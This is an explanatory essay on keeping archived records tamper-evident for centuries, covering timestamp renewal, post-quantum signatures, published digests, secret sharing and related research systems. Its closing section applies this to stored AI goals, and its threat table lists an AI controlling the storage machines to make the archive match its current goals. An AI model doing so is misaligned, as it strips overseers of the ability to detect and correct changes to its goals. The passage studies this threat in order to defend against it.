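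Buldas and Laur advised against using MD5 to hash documents, but in 2006 they saw no evidence against using it higher in the hash tree, where a forger must fit a new digest into a place whose value is already fixed. An archive can't gain much from this distinction, because an evidence record uses the same hash function for the files and the tree.

### What the security proofs require

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed renewing signatures with timestamps in 1991. Their first version was insecure, and they published a corrected one with Dave Bayer in 1993. Archives built standards on the scheme long before anyone had analysed it fully.

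Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann, in *On the Security of Long-lived Archiving Systems*, proved the Evidence Record Syntax secure in a mathematical model by Ran Canetti and colleagues that separates computing time from calendar time. In that model, an attacker can work for an unlimited number of years but can do only a limited amount of computation in each. Geihs (2018) points out in *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality* that the model doesn't let the attacker's technology improve and can't express a security level in bits. He therefore built a model in which the attacker gets faster over time and can switch to new kinds of machine, such as quantum computers. The attacker can also obtain an authority's private key after the key's validity period ends.

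His main theorem for signed timestamps bounds the chance of a forged record by the sum, over all timestamping services, of the chance that the attacker breaks that service before its validity period ends. If there are 2^16 services and each has a 2^−128 chance of being broken in time, the total is at most 2^−112. Since 2^16 services would be enough for more than 200 new ones a year over three centuries, the number of links is not a serious problem.

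The sum includes every service that the court would accept, even those the archive never used, because a forger who breaks any one of them can build a rival record without touching the archive's.

*Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions* (Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann, 2017) analyses a version without signatures, where a trusted public repository stores the root digests. The analysis assumes preimage awareness, which is stronger than collision resistance. Roughly, it means that anyone who publishes a digest and later produces a matching file must have known the file when publishing the digest. In this analysis, an attacker's chance of success grows with the cube of time, so it is 1,000 times higher for an archive ten times as old, a loss of about 10 bits of security. A 256-bit digest can absorb that loss, and a 512-bit digest leaves a much larger margin.

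The arithmetic of renewal therefore works, but the proofs rest on doubtful assumptions. They assume that each algorithm stays sound until its official end date, that the court knows the right dates, and that the authorities put the correct time in their timestamps.

### Whether the warning comes first

An archive can renew its timestamps in time only if someone publishes a warning before the algorithm is broken. Gondrom and colleagues tell archives to watch closely for news of weakening algorithms, but their standard does not specify how.

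Hash functions have a good record of failing slowly enough for archives to renew their timestamps. MD5's users had eight years between Dobbertin's advice and the first public collisions, and SHA-1's had twelve between the first theoretical attack and the first collision. An archive that renewed every two years could have done so four times in the first case and six in the second. Both public breaks were collisions, so honestly made files were still safe afterwards.

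Public-key schemes with more mathematical structure have sometimes been broken with much less warning. SIKE and the smallest version of Rainbow each went from unbroken to breakable on a laptop when a single attack was published, although there had been doubts about some of SIKE's design. HAWK's designers knew of its weakness for about a month before withdrawing it, while everyone else had one day's notice. None of these schemes had become a standard, and ML-DSA has had more scrutiny than any of them. Still, expecting early warning is reasonable for hash functions but rather optimistic for lattices. An archive can therefore choose authorities that sign with SLH-DSA, so that a timestamp should fail only when a hash function does.

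An undisclosed attack gives no warning. Suppose an intelligence agency learns to forge RSA signatures in 2028 and the public finds out in 2031. In 2030 the agency makes a false survey with forged copies of T1 to T4 and gets an SLH-DSA timestamp for it from an honest authority. A court in 2035 that believes RSA was secure until 2031 will accept both the false record and the archive's.

If the true date of the secret break later comes out, the court can tell the forgery from the archive's record, because the forgery's first post-quantum timestamp is from 2030, after the break, and the archive's is from 2027, before it. If the archive had also waited until 2030, its honest record would fail too. Renewing early is therefore worthwhile even when no algorithm has publicly weakened, since it protects the record if the break turns out to have happened earlier than people believed. AI companies are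 already withholding weaknesses in unnamed algorithms, so an archive that still relies on RSA or elliptic curves has no good reason to wait until 2027.

### Lapsed archives and dishonest authorities

Over three centuries, the archive may be the weakest part of the system. Renewing every two years until 2326 takes 150 renewals. If the archive had a 1% chance of missing each one, its chance of completing all 150 would be 0.99^150, or about 22%. By comparison, the 2^−112 chance of a mathematical failure is negligible.

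An archive can survive one missed renewal, because a timestamp that stays sound for ten years gives it about five chances to renew. But archives often miss several renewals in a row, because money runs out or the last person who understood the system retires, and either problem can easily last more than ten years. If RSA were broken during such a gap, the next timestamp would prove no more than the one from 2033 in the earlier example.

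A dishonest timestamping authority can do more damage than its short period of operation suggests. Suppose that in 2035 the neighbour has access to a quantum computer and wants a survey that favours him. He can forge everything up to T4, but he also needs a post-quantum timestamp dated before RSA was broken in 2031, and he can't forge SLH-DSA signatures. If he bribes an authority whose SLH-DSA key dates from 2027 to backdate a timestamp to 2028, that single false date makes 28 years of invented history look genuine.

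Vigil, Demirel and colleagues (2016) designed a reputation system to help archives choose a timestamping authority. A stricter approach is to audit the authorities' work. Buldas, Laud and colleagues proved a timestamping scheme secure under very demanding conditions by adding an auditor who checks each round's root digest. They also showed that any scheme meeting those conditions must report almost every request to the auditor, so the auditor does nearly as much work as the authority. Printing digests in newspapers is a less laborious check on false dates.

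Some archives avoid the growing chain of timestamps by using notaries instead. A notary checks the old evidence and replaces it with one fresh statement that carries the original date. Weinert and colleagues note that this lets a malicious notary backdate documents. A court can't repeat the notary's check afterwards, because the old evidence is gone. For a record that must last 300 years, keeping the old evidence is worth a few extra megabytes of timestamps.

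### Parallel records

Gondrom and colleagues recommend that archives keep at least two evidence records for the same files, with different hash functions and with authorities that use different signature algorithms. This guards against undisclosed attacks. The signature algorithms should differ because a break in one can affect many authorities at once, whereas a stolen key affects only one.

The 2026 deed could have two evidence records, one using SHA-512 with ML-DSA timestamps and the other using SHA3-512 with SLH-DSA timestamps from a different company. A forger would then have to forge both. The second record would remain sound if an undisclosed attack on lattices broke ML-DSA, or if someone bribed an employee at the first timestamp authority. Having both records would also protect against a drafter who could make colliding files under only one of the hash functions.

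As with the founder's two signatures, this works only if the court requires both records, so the archive has to publish that policy in advance, in a form that will survive. A second record also can't prove that a document existed before the record began. If the county archive starts a SHA3-512 record in 2026, it can show that the survey existed in 2026, but only the old record can date the survey to 2000.

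Parallel records don't protect against a lapse if the same institution maintains both, since it will probably neglect them at the same time. Two separately funded archives in different countries would help more and would also make it harder for an insider to change the files before a hash-tree renewal.

### Rules in Germany and the European Union

European law already treats renewal as an ordinary duty. The EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and trust services created a category of qualified preservation services, which must be able to keep a qualified signature trustworthy after its technology has aged. Germany's Trust Services Act of 2017 goes further by requiring that signed, sealed or timestamped data that still needs protection be protected again before the existing signature, seal or timestamp loses its security value.

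TR-ESOR, a technical guideline from the German information security agency BSI, sets out how to do this using the Evidence Record Syntax. It calls for at least one timestamp a day. According to T-Systems, timestamp providers usually choose algorithms from SOG-IS, a European catalogue that lists how long each one is acceptable. For example, the 2015 catalogue accepted 1,976-bit RSA until 2021. T-Systems recommends renewing about every two years instead of waiting for an algorithm to approach its end date. It also recommends keeping parallel hash trees with different hash functions.

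The catalogue provides dates where users could otherwise only hope for an early warning, which helps with budgeting. But a date six years ahead is a forecast by experts who know only the published attacks, so it would not have helped anyone who relied on SIKE, which was broken by a new attack.

For these services, the move to post-quantum signatures is mostly a routine timestamp renewal, provided that an accepted authority offers post-quantum timestamps. If the authority changes its hash function at the same time, the archive has to reread every file. The EU's general roadmap of June 2025 asks member states to begin their transition by the end of 2026, finish the high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and complete as many of the others as feasible by 2035. An archive that got its first post-quantum timestamp in 2034 might be on schedule and still lose all its evidence from before that year, if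 RSA had already been broken. Preservation services therefore belong with the high-risk uses, even though nobody will be harmed on the day an old timestamp fails.

### Two Internet-Drafts of 2026

Two recent proposals adapt evidence records to new uses. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body, and neither is a standard.

*Post-Quantum Evidence Records with Algorithm Agility (Wathīqa Profile)* (Alhemeiri, 2026) proposes records in which each link contains a new signature on the data, made with a new algorithm. An ordinary timestamp renewal can already move from RSA to SLH-DSA, as in the survey's record, so Alhemeiri overstates the difference when he presents this as something the 2007 standard lacks. His more useful addition is evidence that a link is no older than its stated date. The signature includes a random number that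 a public service published at a known time, so nobody could have made the signature earlier.

Alhemeiri acknowledges that the keys of those who witness each link also have to change over the decades. He proposes that a quorum authorise each new key in a permanent public list. Without such a list, he thinks, nobody could maintain the set of trusted keys for a century. His software ran into a smaller version of this problem on 5 September 2026, when the random-number service named a new certificate but issued signatures that matched neither its new key nor its old one. He states that no independent cryptographer has reviewed his security argument.

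Schrock (2026), in *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)*, applies renewal to receipts showing that a named person authorised a high-risk action, for example by a software agent. Companies have to keep such records for five years under the EU's rules for financial firms and for six under some American health and securities rules. Someone checking a receipt needs no internet connection. The program confirms that:

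- the receipt matches the digest in the record;
- every timestamp has a valid signature from an authority that the checker chose to trust beforehand;
- each timestamp covers the one before it;
- the dates always increase.

Any failure makes the whole record invalid. Schrock acknowledges that the chain can't show whether a renewal came before the old algorithm broke, and that a valid record doesn't mean the authorised action was right. He also warns that if a company anchors its renewals only in its own log, they add no evidence beyond the company's word. He therefore suggests that independent witnesses sign the state of the log, but notes that a single witness can't detect a company showing different logs to different people.

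A more basic gap in Schrock's draft is that nothing hashes the receipt again. The chain moves from SHA-256 to SHA-384, but each new link covers only the previous timestamp, so the first link still identifies the receipt by its SHA-256 digest. Anyone who could find second preimages for SHA-256 could replace the receipt, and every later link would still pass. Hash-tree renewal is meant to prevent this. Alhemeiri's format has a similar weakness, because it identifies the data throughout by a single SHA3-256 hash tree and has no step for replacing it.

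This hardly matters over five or six years, since no one is close to finding a second preimage for SHA-256. A trust that adopted either format for a deed that has to last 300 years would need to add the missing step by hashing the original file with the new function each time the hash function changes and including that digest in the new link.

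## Archives that do not depend on a single hard problem

A dishonest timestamping authority or a signature algorithm that fails early can ruin an evidence record. An archive can rely less on any one signer by publishing its digests, by authenticating files with a shared secret, or by dividing its data among several institutions.

### Linked timestamps

A timestamping service with a valid key can sign any date it likes. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to stop it. They started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to slip in an entry later. In their scheme, the service numbers its certificates and puts data from each one into the next. The certificate for request n is

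C(n) = (n, t(n), id(n), y(n), L(n))

where t is the time, id is the client's number, y is the digest she submitted, and L is the link to the previous request:

L(n) = (t(n−1), id(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1)))

The service signs the certificate and later tells the client who made the next request.

Suppose the founder's deed is request 500, and in 2035 a relative bribes the service to replace it with a different deed. Client 501 holds a certificate that contains the founder's digest, and client 502 holds one that contains a hash that depends on that digest. The service can't recall those certificates, so it would have to find a false deed that fits the existing chain. It can't postdate a document either, because the certificate would need digests that nobody has submitted yet.

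A forger could still invent a series of false clients long enough to exhaust anyone who checks. The scheme also depends on clients keeping their certificates. Haber and Stornetta reduced this dependence by linking each request to the next k requests, so that a court could ask any of k clients, but after 300 years the court would probably find none of them.

Their other scheme has no central service. The founder's software feeds the deed's digest into a public random-number generator, which picks k witnesses from a directory, and each witness signs the digest and the time. A forger must find a digest for which the generator picks only dishonest witnesses, which takes about (1/ε)^k attempts if a fraction ε of the directory is dishonest. If half the directory is dishonest, 128 witnesses raise this to 2^128 attempts. If 90% is dishonest, the same protection takes about 840 witnesses. But the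 witnesses use ordinary digital signatures, so this evidence weakens over time like any other signed record.

### Newspapers

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes a time-stamping service that does not rely on other clients to store anything. The service combines many digests in a hash tree and prints the root in a newspaper that many libraries keep on microfilm.

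By August 1994, such roots had appeared weekly in the Sunday New York Times for more than two years, according to a mailing-list message by May (1994). Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, continued the practice. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) has photographs from 2018 of Haber with the current digest circled in red. The business never succeeded. In an interview for BSV Blockchain's *The little-known history of blockchain, as told by its inventors*, Haber said that companies were happy to rely on ordinary file dates. If Surety disappears, libraries will still have the printed digests.

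To change one of those digests, a forger would have to alter every copy of the newspaper that a court might consult. Maniatis and colleagues point out that the court must also find the right value and make sure that the service published only one for that week. Their proposed system, Prokopius, replaces the newspaper with an archive that many independent timestamping services run together. The services agree on each entry using a protocol that tolerates some dishonest members. In simulations with 148 members, a round took a couple of days even when an attacker did as much damage as the design allows for.

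### Estonia's hash calendar

Estonia's government has used a system called keyless signatures, from the company Guardtime, to protect official registers. Buldas, Kroonmaa and Laanoja (2013) describe how it works in *Keyless Signatures’ Infrastructure*:

1. The user's software hashes the document.
2. Every second, a network of servers combines all the digests it has received into one temporary hash tree.
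3. The root of that tree becomes the next leaf of a permanent tree, the hash calendar, and the operator publishes the calendar's root.

A hash calendar is a hash tree that gains one leaf per second, so a leaf's position shows its time and no one has to sign a date. Three centuries contain about 9.5 billion seconds, and a path through a tree of that size needs at most 34 digests, or about a kilobyte with SHA-256. A court checks the document against the published root, so there is no old private key for a thief to steal. To backdate a document, someone would have to replace every root published after the false date.

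These records date a document but don't identify its author. *Efficient Quantum-Immune Keyless Signatures with Identity* (Buldas, Laanoja and Truu, 2014) adds personal signatures using only hash functions and a server. Roughly, the signer commits in advance to a long sequence of passwords, each valid for one second. To sign a document, she hashes it together with the current password, gets a timestamp for the hash, and then reveals the password. By then the password has expired, so a thief can't use it.

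### Anchoring in Bitcoin

Bitcoin can take the place of the newspaper. A user puts a digest, or the root of a hash tree, into a transaction, and a miner includes that transaction in a block. Each block contains the digest of the one before, as in Haber and Stornetta's chain. To add a block, a miner has to keep guessing until the block's own digest falls below a target. To change a block from 2026, a forger has to redo the guessing for that block and every later one, and overtake the miners who are still extending the real chain.

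Defeating that protection is expensive today but gets cheaper over time. Repeating all the mining to date, which Buterin put at about 2^96 hashes, would take about 330 terawatt-hours on good current machines, or $16 billion of electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour. If the energy per hash halves every two years, the bill in 2046 will be about $16 million. Old blocks will then be safe only if miners are still working or if people have kept copies of the genuine chain. The block headers, which are all a court needs to check the chain, total roughly 80 megabytes so far, so any library could store them.

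Someone with a quantum computer that breaks Bitcoin's elliptic-curve signatures could steal coins but couldn't alter old blocks. But the thefts might drive miners away, so the timestamps also depend indirectly on those signatures.

Todd, who wrote the timestamping software OpenTimestamps, gives the example of a break-in at a data centre. Timestamps can prove that some records existed before the intrusion, which narrows what the auditors have to examine. They don't help with records made afterwards, or if nobody knows when the intruders got in.

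*Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), an Internet-Draft, applies the idea to an AI laboratory that registers its model weights and safety evaluations. Regulators want to confirm that the lab did not register the weights late and backdate the claim. The draft acknowledges that its reference software gets block headers from a single website, which makes a result "unverifiable" under the draft's own rules. A court that also got its headers from one website would again be trusting a single institution.

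### Why a sound hash function is still necessary

| Record | What a forger must do if the hash function is sound |
|---|---|
| Linked timestamps | Replace certificates that other clients hold, or invent a long false chain |
| Newspaper | Alter every copy that a court might consult |
| Hash calendar | Replace all the roots published since the date in question |
| Bitcoin | Redo the guessing for the block and all later ones, and get people to accept the new chain |

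A forger who can find second preimages can leave the newspaper alone and make a false deed that fits under the genuine printed root. So the archive still has to rehash the deed before such forgery becomes possible, as in a hash-tree renewal, and publish the new digest. Haber and Stornetta's first method of renewal left out the document, a mistake that Bayer and colleagues corrected.

Haber and Stornetta also argued that a forger would need more than a collision, because both files have to make sense. They estimated that only about one in 128^N strings of N bytes is plausible English. The people who forged MD5 and SHA-1 signatures got around this by hiding random-looking data in public keys and image files. The argument is therefore much stronger for an archive that accepts only plain text.

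A short public record does not need a hash function. If the trust prints the whole deed in the newspaper, the court can read it there.

### Authentication with a shared secret

The one-time tag described earlier, s × m + t, resists any amount of computing power, but it covers only one number and uses up its secret. In 1981 Mark Wegman and Larry Carter showed how to reuse part of the secret for many messages. In a common version of their method, the founder and the court share a secret number k and a list of random masks, r(1), r(2) and so on. She splits message i into L numbers, m1 to mL, and attaches

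tag = m1 × k + m2 × k² + … + mL × k^L + r(i)

keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p.

Suppose p is 101, k is 3 and the mask is 50. The message is 7, 20, 5, recording plot 7, an area of 20 hectares and a rent of 5. The tag is 21 + 180 + 135 + 50 = 386, which leaves 83 when divided by 101. A forger who wants to raise the rent to 6 has to add k³ to the tag. Because of the mask, the tag he has seen fits all 101 possible values of k equally well. Each value gives a different k³, so his chance of guessing the new tag is 1 in 101.

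For any other message of the same length, the change in the tag is a polynomial in k of degree at most L. Such a polynomial takes any particular value for at most L choices of k, so the chance of a successful forgery is at most L/p. If p is just above 2^128 and a one-gigabyte file is cut into L = 2^26 pieces of 16 bytes, that chance is at most 2^−102. More computing power doesn't help, because the forger can test a guess only by submitting it to the court. Even a million attempts would raise the chance only to about 2^−82.

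Every message needs a fresh 16-byte mask. If the founder uses the same mask twice, a forger can subtract one tag from the other and solve the resulting equation for k.

The one-time tag still requires someone to keep a secret for 300 years. Anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, so the public can never check the deed. If the secret is lost, nobody can check the deed, and if someone copies the secret, nothing in the file will show it.

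The founder could depend less on one keeper by sharing a different secret with each of five institutions and attaching one tag per secret, totalling 80 bytes. If the court requires at least three confirmations, a forger needs the secrets of three institutions. The founder would have to destroy her own copies of the secrets, because anyone who found them could forge all five tags.

### Splitting a secret among several holders

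Secret sharing divides a secret so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it but any smaller group learns nothing. Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 42, and any three of four holders should be able to recover it. The founder picks two random numbers, say 17 and 5, and uses them in a polynomial:

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x²

With arithmetic modulo 101 again, the shares are f(1) = 64, f(2) = 96, f(3) = 37 and f(4) = 89. Three points determine a parabola, so three holders can work out f(0), which is the secret. For the first three, the formula is

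f(0) = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 192 − 288 + 37 = −59

which is 42 modulo 101. Two holders alone learn nothing, because for every possible secret from 0 to 100 exactly one parabola passes through that secret and their two points.

A thief might collect shares one at a time over a century. To guard against this, the holders periodically refresh their shares by adding the values of a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0, such as 30x + 8x². The shares become 1, 87, 98 and 34, and the secret is still 42. A thief who combines the first two old shares with the third new one gets 2 instead of 42.

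Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of leaking its share in any five-year period, independently of the others. A single keeper of the whole secret would have a 64% chance of leaking it within a century. If the secret is split among four holders who never refresh their shares, the chance that at least three shares leak is still 55%. If the holders refresh their shares every five years, that chance falls to about 1%.

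The same arrangement is much worse at preventing loss. If each holder also has a 5% chance of losing its share in each period, there is about a 25% chance that two will lose theirs in the same period at some point in the century, destroying the secret. With seven holders, any four of whom can rebuild the secret, the chances of a leak and of a loss are each about 0.4%. These estimates assume that holders fail independently, but real institutions do not, and a war or a common software flaw could affect several at once.

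Secret sharing on its own is poor at detecting changes. If the third holder reports 38 instead of 37, the formula gives 43, with no sign of an error. A fourth share would expose the error, because the four points would not fit one parabola, but the court would need a fifth to identify a single liar.

### LINCOS, PROPYLA and ELSA

*LINCOS* (Braun, Buchmann and colleagues, 2017) describes the first storage system to combine secret sharing with renewable timestamps. The system splits each document among four holders, any three of whom can rebuild it. A separate evidence service keeps the timestamps and never receives the document.

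An ordinary evidence record gives the timestamping authority a digest, which might reveal something about the document if the hash function weakens. LINCOS instead timestamps a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which reveals nothing about the document even to someone with unlimited computing power. But a commitment that hides its contents perfectly must also be consistent with every other document, so an owner with enough computing power could open it to show a different one. No commitment can prevent both disclosure and substitution against unlimited computing power, so LINCOS renews its commitments as well as its timestamps.

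The shares travel over a quantum network in Tokyo, which generates secret keys for one-time-pad encryption and authenticates messages with the Wegman–Carter method. At the network's rate of 40 kilobits per second, collecting enough key material to send one gigabyte took 2.3 days. With refreshes every two years, the system could protect about 158 gigabytes. The evidence record for one document was much smaller, growing to about 500 kilobytes over a simulated century, and took ten seconds to check.

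The plan for that century is outdated. It assumed that 2,048-bit RSA timestamps would be safe until 2040 and 6,144-bit ones until 2116, but Shor's algorithm solves both the problem behind RSA and the one behind the plan's commitments. Someone could use a quantum computer to forge the documents' history, though not to read them. According to TU Darmstadt's *Keeping health data under lock and key*, a Japanese hospital operator joined the project in 2017.

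In *ELSA*, Geihs and Buchmann (2018) replaced these commitments with hash-based ones and planned to move from RSA to XMSS, a hash-based signature scheme, after 2030. They also put the commitments for a set of documents into one hash tree, so that a single timestamp covers them all.

Their experiment simulated a doctor's office over 100 years. Every month the software added ten 10-kilobyte records, for 12,000 records in all. Every year it retrieved and checked one record from each previous year. It renewed the timestamps every two years, the shares every five and the commitments every ten.

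| Measurement | LINCOS | ELSA |
|---|---|---|
| Running time for the whole century | 6.81 hours | 24 minutes |
| Timestamp renewal in 2116 | 21.89 minutes | 0.34 seconds |
| Evidence service's storage at the end | 1.75 GB | 17.27 MB |
| Storage per holder at the end | 559 MB | 748 MB |

The records total only 120 megabytes, while ELSA's four holders store about three gigabytes between them, 25 times as much. That would still fit on a cheap memory stick. The experiment shows that the computing demands are manageable, but it couldn't test whether four institutions would keep cooperating for a century.

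*PROPYLA* (Geihs, Karvelas and colleagues, 2018) also hides which records the owner reads. If someone looks up only the parts of a genome associated with a certain disease, the storage companies could guess the reason without seeing the data. To prevent this, PROPYLA reads and rewrites several records at each access and shuffles their positions. After a century, each holder would store about 150 kilobytes of evidence for every record, more than the record itself, which was 100 kilobytes in the tests. Reading one record out of 65,536 would take about 3.7 seconds of computation.

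In all three systems, only the secrecy is information-theoretic. Geihs and Buchmann prove that an attacker with unlimited computing power learns practically nothing from the evidence service and any two of the four holders. The proof assumes perfectly private connections. If a quantum network isn't available, they recommend AES-256, but anyone who records the traffic could then read it if that cipher is ever broken. PROPYLA's hiding of access patterns from the storage servers is also information-theoretic.

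Proof that a document is unchanged still depends on renewed signatures, commitments and timestamps, as in an evidence record. These archives protect secrecy differently because they can renew a timestamp before it weakens, but can't take back an encrypted file that somebody has already copied.

### What has to hold for a century

| Method | Algorithm | Secret | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest in a newspaper | The hash function must resist second preimages until the next renewal | None | Genuine copies must survive in at least a few libraries |
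| Wegman–Carter tag | None | Must survive and never leak | The keeper must be honest |
| Secret sharing, 3 of 4 | None, if the connections are perfectly private | Fewer than three shares may leak between refreshes | At least three holders must keep their shares and report them honestly |
| Integrity in LINCOS, PROPYLA and ELSA | Each signature, hash and commitment scheme must last until its renewal | The authorities' keys must not leak while in use | The authorities must give correct dates, and someone must carry out every renewal |

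Printing a digest in a newspaper suits the founder's deed best, because the deed has to stay unchanged but doesn't have to be secret. It also withstands neglect better than the other methods. A trust that printed a SHA-512 digest in 2026 and forgot about it for 80 years could still rely on it, as long as nobody had learned to find second preimages for SHA-512 and a library still had the page. An evidence record neglected for as long would probably have lost its proof of the original date, and shares that nobody had refreshed might have leaked or disappeared.

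## Keeping tampering with stored AI goals detectable for centuries

The founder's deed is a short text that a court might read once in 300 years. The goals of a long-lived AI system could be stored in a file of several terabytes that machines read every day, and anyone who secretly changed it might gain control of whatever the system runs. No such system exists yet, but some people have argued in detail that one is possible.

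Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve complex goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions, without losing any information. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Institutions run by such systems could keep pursuing the stored goals until an outside force stopped them. They use "lock-in" to mean an event after which some important feature of the future, such as the values of those in power, is much less uncertain than before. They say little about how likely it is that goals will be preserved this way.

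Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) proposes storing goals as minds because written goals leave too much out. For example, nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a technology they never saw. An emulated human brain could answer such questions about its own views. So could an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the people whose goals it has to preserve. Error correction would protect the stored mind from small faults, and copies in many places would protect it from fires and earthquakes.

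### Random faults and deliberate changes

A reader named Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden assumed that each bit has about a 1.5 × 10^-11 chance of flipping each day. He would store every bit five times and reset all five copies to the majority value once a day, so an error would survive only if at least three copies flipped on the same day. The whole petabyte would then have a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. Keeping five copies at each of five sites, in case of larger accidents, would bring the total to 25 times the original storage.

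By the same arithmetic, a single copy of a two-terabyte file would collect about 44 million flipped bits in 500 years. With five copies and a daily vote, the chance of even one error is about one in ten trillion.

An attacker, however, can coordinate his changes. If he makes the same change to three of the five copies on one day, the next vote, meant to repair accidental damage, would overwrite the two unaltered copies. That would make his change permanent and remove the evidence of it.

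Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge this limit in the Forethought version, which notes that error correction works only if faults are largely independent, and that this isn't a safe assumption for large-scale interference. It concludes that only worldwide catastrophes or "intelligent action" could disrupt a well-copied institution. To deal with hostile people, it proposes surveillance by loyal AI systems, which would greatly outnumber them. But the loyalty of those systems depends on their goals, which are what an attacker would want to change. Finnveden and his co-authors also say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control such an institution would need, because a hack could do worldwide damage where power is centralised.

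Even accidents are less independent than Finnveden's calculation assumes. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, cite a six-month log of 368 disk drives in which a single power cut caused 22% of all machine restarts. They also describe a data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its backup across the river took over correctly, but staff could not reach it through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually failed too.

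In a model by Baker and colleagues, two copies checked three times a year have a 0.8% chance of both being lost within 50 years. If one fault makes a second ten times as likely, the chance rises to 7.8%. Adding copies helps little unless they are independent. An administrator who can write to every copy can corrupt them all, so Baker and colleagues count attacks and insiders among the causes of correlated faults.

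A digest kept where an attacker can't change it will expose his edit to a file, even if he has altered every copy.

### How goals could drift while the file stays intact

Several critics think that storing an AI's goals accurately is the easy part. Tomasik points out in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that an AI's goals may not be in any one place and could instead emerge from many interacting parts, as they seem to in human brains and societies. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an AI that modifies itself a billion times, with a separate chance of error each time, is almost certain to go wrong. Even if that chance were one in a billion, the original goals would have about a 37% chance of surviving.

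The Forethought version acknowledges that error correction can't guarantee that an AI keeps its values, because an AI that learns about the world may change them while running exactly as designed. It proposes restarting an unchanged copy of the original whenever a difficult question comes up. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, applies this to an AI that enforces a constitution. The AI's owners would store copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, and periodically reload the original to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

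Anyone who alters the stored original would therefore control the check as well. The risk is greatest if future AI systems keep their goals in a separate module, because a small file is a convenient target for an attacker. Jim Buhler, another reader, suggested that lock-in would happen by default in such systems, without any elaborate institution. Finnveden replied that error correction and enough copies would preserve such a system's goals, as long as nobody modified the file.

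Wei Dai raised a problem that no archive can solve. He imagined a civilisation committed to maximising pleasure, in which an AI finds a convincing but wrong argument for a more efficient way to produce it. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that most of the civilisation's AIs share. Finnveden answered that many different people and AIs could review such arguments under different conditions. An extremely cautious civilisation could also keep its AIs away from philosophy, though he thought that a bad idea. Dai replied that how much value lock-in would lose matters more than whether it is feasible, since a method that threw away 99% of the future's value would hardly be worth having. His original objection seems right to me, particularly when the reviewers are copies of one mind, since restarting a thousand copies and taking a vote doesn't help if they all have the same flaw.

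Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and he says that software "consistently rots". This describes software that people keep adapting well, but a stored file can stay the same for as long as someone maintains it, even as the machines and programs needed to run it disappear. Tomasik also quotes Hanson's argument that AIs with well-protected values could still lose influence to competitors with different ones. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, similarly expected natural selection among rival institutions. If they are right, the archive could still reveal any tampering with an AI's goals after that AI has lost its influence.

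### Whether durable goals are desirable

Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts that digital systems could preserve goals almost perfectly and sees this as the danger. It notes that each change of leader in North Korea has brought some variation despite the regime's efforts to prevent it, and argues that a digital ruler would not vary in that way. The group suggests adding random noise to such a system's weights, restarting it regularly or limiting its lifespan. It admits that noise would probably make the system worse at everything, including the tasks people want it to do.

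Hanson worries more generally that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values, even for the sake of careful moral reflection, could freeze the values it happens to favour. MacAskill describes how this might start small. Leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Finnveden and his co-authors agree that locking in bad values could be catastrophic. They also see a case for making some things last, such as basic human rights, and think it might be good for an institution to resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

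These are strong reasons not to make an AI's goals permanent. But tampering can be detectable even if the goals are allowed to change, because an archive can record a new version as easily as it can confirm an old one. The file should therefore include a rule for amending the goals and a date when they lapse, say after 50 years, unless the people affected reapprove them. The archive would keep every version, and a change would count as tampering only if it broke the amendment rule.

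The scheme can still do harm. Under a tyrant, it would also expose an official who quietly made the goals less cruel. If the people living under an AI system have no way to amend its goals, it would be better not to protect those goals this way.

### What to store and who might change it

A written specification of the goals might take a megabyte. The trust could print it in full and deposit it in libraries, where people could check it without a hash function, but later readers might understand the words differently. The weights of a network with a trillion parameters take two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. They contain far more detail but are useless without the program that runs them, and a small change to that program could change the network's answers.

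To consult a reference mind in 2526, people would need the specification, the weights, the program and a description of a simple computer that can run the program. The archive should also include several thousand test questions with the exact answers recorded in 2026. The program should use whole-number arithmetic, because machines round fractions differently and might give different answers. All of this goes into a single bundle so that one digest covers it.

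| Attacker | Advantage | Likely attack | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Centuries of time and better computers | Forge old signatures for a rival bundle | Digests printed before the forgery |
| Custodian | Access to a copy and a part in renewals | Swap the bundle just before someone rehashes it | The old digest and other custodians' copies |
| Successor regime | Power over every institution in its territory | Replace the bundle and its records together | Copies and records abroad |
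| The AI itself | Control of the machines that store and check the bundle | Make the archive match its current goals | Checks on machines it does not run |

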